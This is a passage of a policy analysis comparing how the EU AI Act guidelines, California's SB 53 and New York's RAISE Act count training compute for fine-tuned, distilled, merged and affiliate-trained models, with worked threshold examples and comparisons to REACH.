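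The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. It gives no calculation for choosing a third rather than a quarter or a half.

The consequences of crossing the limit depend heavily on the base model. If the base has no systemic risk, the modifier must document its changes, summarise the data it used and apply a copyright policy to them. If the base has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the other systemic-risk duties.

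In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications met the test. For a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold is 10^25 operations. That much compute would cost about USD 11 million at the chip prices assumed earlier, so only well-funded companies are likely to come near it. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the treatment of modified models.

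The guidelines don't explain whether two modifications by the same company count together. A company could modify a model in spring and again in autumn, each time using 20% of the compute used to train the base model, and argue that neither modification exceeds the one-third threshold. Adding the two together would better fit the rule's purpose, since the Commission cares about how much the model has changed.

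California's law has no one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass 10^26 operations. Read literally, this excludes a company that slightly modifies someone else's very large model, because the company itself used little compute. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who builds on a model also uses the compute used to train it, but that reading would make a hobbyist who fine-tuned an open model of that size a frontier developer, which the legislature almost certainly did not intend.

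An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed compute threshold for modifications. Using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That threshold is 30% of the compute for a base model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one third, but 3% for one trained with 10^27.

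### A base of 3 × 10^25 operations with 2 × 10^24 more

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and someone then modifies it with 2 × 10^24 more. The modification uses about 7% as many operations as the original training, and the total is 3.2 × 10^25.

| Who modifies it | EU | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Its systemic-risk duties continue, and it updates its documents and risk assessment | No duties, because the total is below 10^26 |
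| An affiliate working on the developer's behalf | The developer's duties also cover the modified model | No duties |
| An affiliate working for itself | Probably no duties as a provider | No duties |
| A stranger | No duties as a provider | No duties |

In the EU, the original developer keeps its duties for the base model in every row of the table. An unaffiliated developer that modifies the model may also have duties under other parts of the AI Act for a product it builds with the model. The original developer also seems to have some responsibility for the risks of small modifications. The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot foresee the effects of a modification above one third, which suggests that the provider should consider the likely effects of smaller ones.

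The affiliate's position is uncertain because the guidelines do not mention affiliates. They apply the one-third rule to companies "distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf". A sister company is legally distinct, so its position depends on whether it acts on the developer's behalf. The Commission decides case by case and considers who controls the model's weights. If the affiliate can only send training data to a system that the developer runs, the developer looks more like the modifier.

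In this example, the base model and the modified model are both well above the EU threshold and well below the American one. Rules for derivative models matter more when the base is just below a threshold and the modification takes the total over it. The next table uses a base at 90% of each threshold and a modification at 20%.

| Who modifies it | EU: 9 × 10^24 plus 2 × 10^24 | California: 9 × 10^25 plus 2 × 10^25 |
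|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Must notify the Commission | Becomes a frontier developer |
| A stranger | Not a provider, since the modification is 22% of the base | Not a frontier developer, on a literal reading |

If an unaffiliated developer modifies a base model that was just below the threshold, the finished model can exceed the threshold and apparently nobody has to report it. The EU limits this gap. A developer whose modification uses more than a third of the base model's compute becomes a provider and must count the compute in the weights it reused. A base model just below 10^25 operations could therefore reach only about 1.33 × 10^25 before this rule applies, and the Commission can also designate models below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. In California, the unaffiliated developer could add almost 10^26 operations of its own to a base just below 10^26, so the total could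 approach 2 × 10^26.

### Distillation and other forms of reuse

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The EU count leaves out the teacher's own training, so the student's total can be small. Suppose a teacher uses 10^24 operations to produce private text, and a student takes 5 × 10^24 operations to train on it. The student's total is 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold even if training the teacher took 3 × 10^25.

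The guidelines are less clear about a provider that distils its own model. They list distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where a model ends, so they treat all of a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. On that reading, the student shares the teacher's systemic-risk status. But the rule for counting compute leaves the teacher out, which makes sense only if the two are separate models. The Commission has not said which reading applies.

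Neither California's law nor the amended RAISE Act mentions distillation. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models if their compute cost more than USD 5 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes. New York dropped this provision when it adopted California's definitions.

Pistillo and Villalobos examined how far definitions based on training compute fail to cover such practices. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, and their analysis of US rules concerns the 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. The table compares their proposals with the current rules.

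| Practice | Their estimate of its effect | Their proposal | Present rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 15% more compute gives a measurable improvement | Count it only above 15% of the original compute | All three laws count an original developer's fine-tuning |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, and lower the threshold tenfold for reused models | The EU leaves out the teacher's training, and the American laws are silent |
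| Expansion, which adds untrained parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the EU threshold to between 2 and 5 × 10^24 for expanded models | The EU counts the old model's compute but makes no allowance for the saving |
| Extra compute for each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more per answer can replace about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent in training compute | None of the three laws counts it |

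The 15% figure comes from a published scaling law, in which a model's prediction error is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.15. Repeated runs vary by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for a 2% improvement, which is unlikely to be chance. That improvement requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. They rounded the 14.4% increase up to 15%.

This calculation is weak because the formula describes pretraining on broad data, while fine-tuning usually relies on a small, specially chosen set. The 15% rule would also narrow the present laws. If a developer fine-tunes its own model of 9 × 10^25 operations with 1.2 × 10^25 more, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 and California's law covers it. Under the proposal, the fine-tuning would not count because it is only 13% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to spare regulators from tracking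 huge numbers of small modifications, which usually take less than 1% of the original compute. California's law already avoids most of that work because it is based on the compute each developer has used.

The tenfold reduction for distilled models is also rough. In one cited experiment, the best distilled models matched others while using 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Another developer distilled a model with a fiftieth of the teacher's compute. A threshold ten times lower would therefore cover many distilled models that are less capable than models just below the ordinary threshold.

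Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that a developer could keep a large teacher model secret and release only the student. California's law partly addresses this, because anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whether or not they release it. A large developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. In the EU, a model counts as on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for others. Training a commercial student model might be such a process.

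### Which companies count together

California and New York include affiliates' revenue when they apply their USD 500 million revenue test for the heavier duties. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a parent with it, including through intermediaries. A laboratory with USD 80 million in revenue is therefore a large developer if its parent company has revenue of USD 2 billion.

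New York's original RAISE Act instead looked at a developer's spending on compute, with thresholds of USD 5 million for a single frontier model and USD 100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The total would have added up a developer's work on different models, which neither state now does.

The revenue test may count revenue from outside the corporate group. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. An investor would need to control the developer, however, and the law's definitions do not specify what share of a company gives control.

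The American laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues the training with another 8 × 10^25. The model has taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations in total, yet neither subsidiary has used more than 10^26. On a literal reading of California's law, neither is a frontier developer, whatever the group's revenue. REACH likewise counts affiliates together for the fee reduction, but each legal entity counts its own tonnes.

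New York has a stronger case for treating the two subsidiaries as a single developer, because its law defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's law also uses "person" in its definition of a frontier developer but does not define the word there.

The EU would probably cover both subsidiaries in another way. A company that has a model developed and markets it under its own name is the provider, so it is responsible for all the compute. This is the reverse of toll manufacture under REACH, where the plant, not its customer, must register. Even if the second subsidiary worked independently, it would have used as much compute as the original, far more than a third.

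| Law | What affiliates add together | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| REACH | Staff and turnover, for the fee | Tonnes |
| California's SB 53 | Revenue | Compute, on a literal reading |
| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue, and probably compute if they act in concert | Compute, if they act independently |
| EU AI Act | Compute, if one develops the model for the other | Modifications up to a third, if the affiliate works for itself |

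New York will also make it easier to see who belongs to a group. A large developer must file a statement of its owners, which lists everyone with a stake of at least 5% if the company is privately held. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. The office receiving the statements publishes only a list of the developers that have filed. ClientEarth has asked for similar information about parent companies under REACH.

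The owners' statement may not reveal a split training run, because only large frontier developers have to file it. Two subsidiaries that each claim to be below 10^26 operations would be exempt.

### A new model or a new version

In the EU, an original provider gains little by calling a release a new version of an existing model, because its compute accumulates either way. It could gain by calling a modified model a new model if that reset the count to zero, but the name doesn't affect the count. The most useful evidence of whether a model is new is the weights the training run started from, which the developer's own records should identify. If those weights came from the earlier model, the earlier compute counts.

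In California and New York, a frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The laws do not define "substantially", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A large developer can therefore choose a test that few of its updates will meet, but it then has to follow that test. In New York, failing to do so can cost up to USD 1 million the first time and up to USD 3 million after that. A smaller frontier developer must also publish the reports but does not have to write a framework, so it may have no written test.

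In April 2025, before these laws existed, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanied its major models, saying that it was not a frontier model. Critics objected, but the reports were voluntary and no legal definition could settle the dispute. Under the present American laws, OpenAI would first have to establish the model's total training compute, including that of any earlier model it was built on. If the total exceeded 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have to produce a report if GPT-4.1 was a new model, or if it was a modified one and OpenAI's own test treated the changes as substantial.

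Someone who suspects that a developer has divided its work to avoid a threshold needs the same kinds of evidence as in a tonnage case. Training logs show how much compute each company used, and contracts show whom it worked for. Neither shows why the work was divided, since a group may have had a research company training base models and product companies adapting them before any threshold existed. A record that the developer planned one modification at 40% of the base model's compute, then split it into two of 20% each after legal advice, would be much stronger evidence of motive.

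### Where compute does not add up like tonnes

If two affiliates each import 60 tonnes of the same chemical, the combined 120 tonnes gives a better idea of how much of it people may encounter than either figure alone. If the affiliates each train a separate model with 6 × 10^24 operations, neither model is likely to have the capabilities expected at the combined 1.2 × 10^25. Adding up totals by corporate group would therefore make sense for chemicals, but for compute only where the affiliates worked on one model.

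Even for a single model, total compute can be a poor guide to capability. If a developer merges the weights of those two models, the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25 operations under the EU guidelines, which is above the threshold, although it may be little better than either original. Fine-tuning often adjusts how a model uses the abilities it already has and adds few new ones. But Pistillo and Villalobos mention a training method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A company that used this method on someone else's model would be far below the one-third limit.

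The Commission has some room to correct for this. Its one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission can find that a smaller modification changed a model significantly, and it can revise its guidelines without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature must adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general change the definitions directly.
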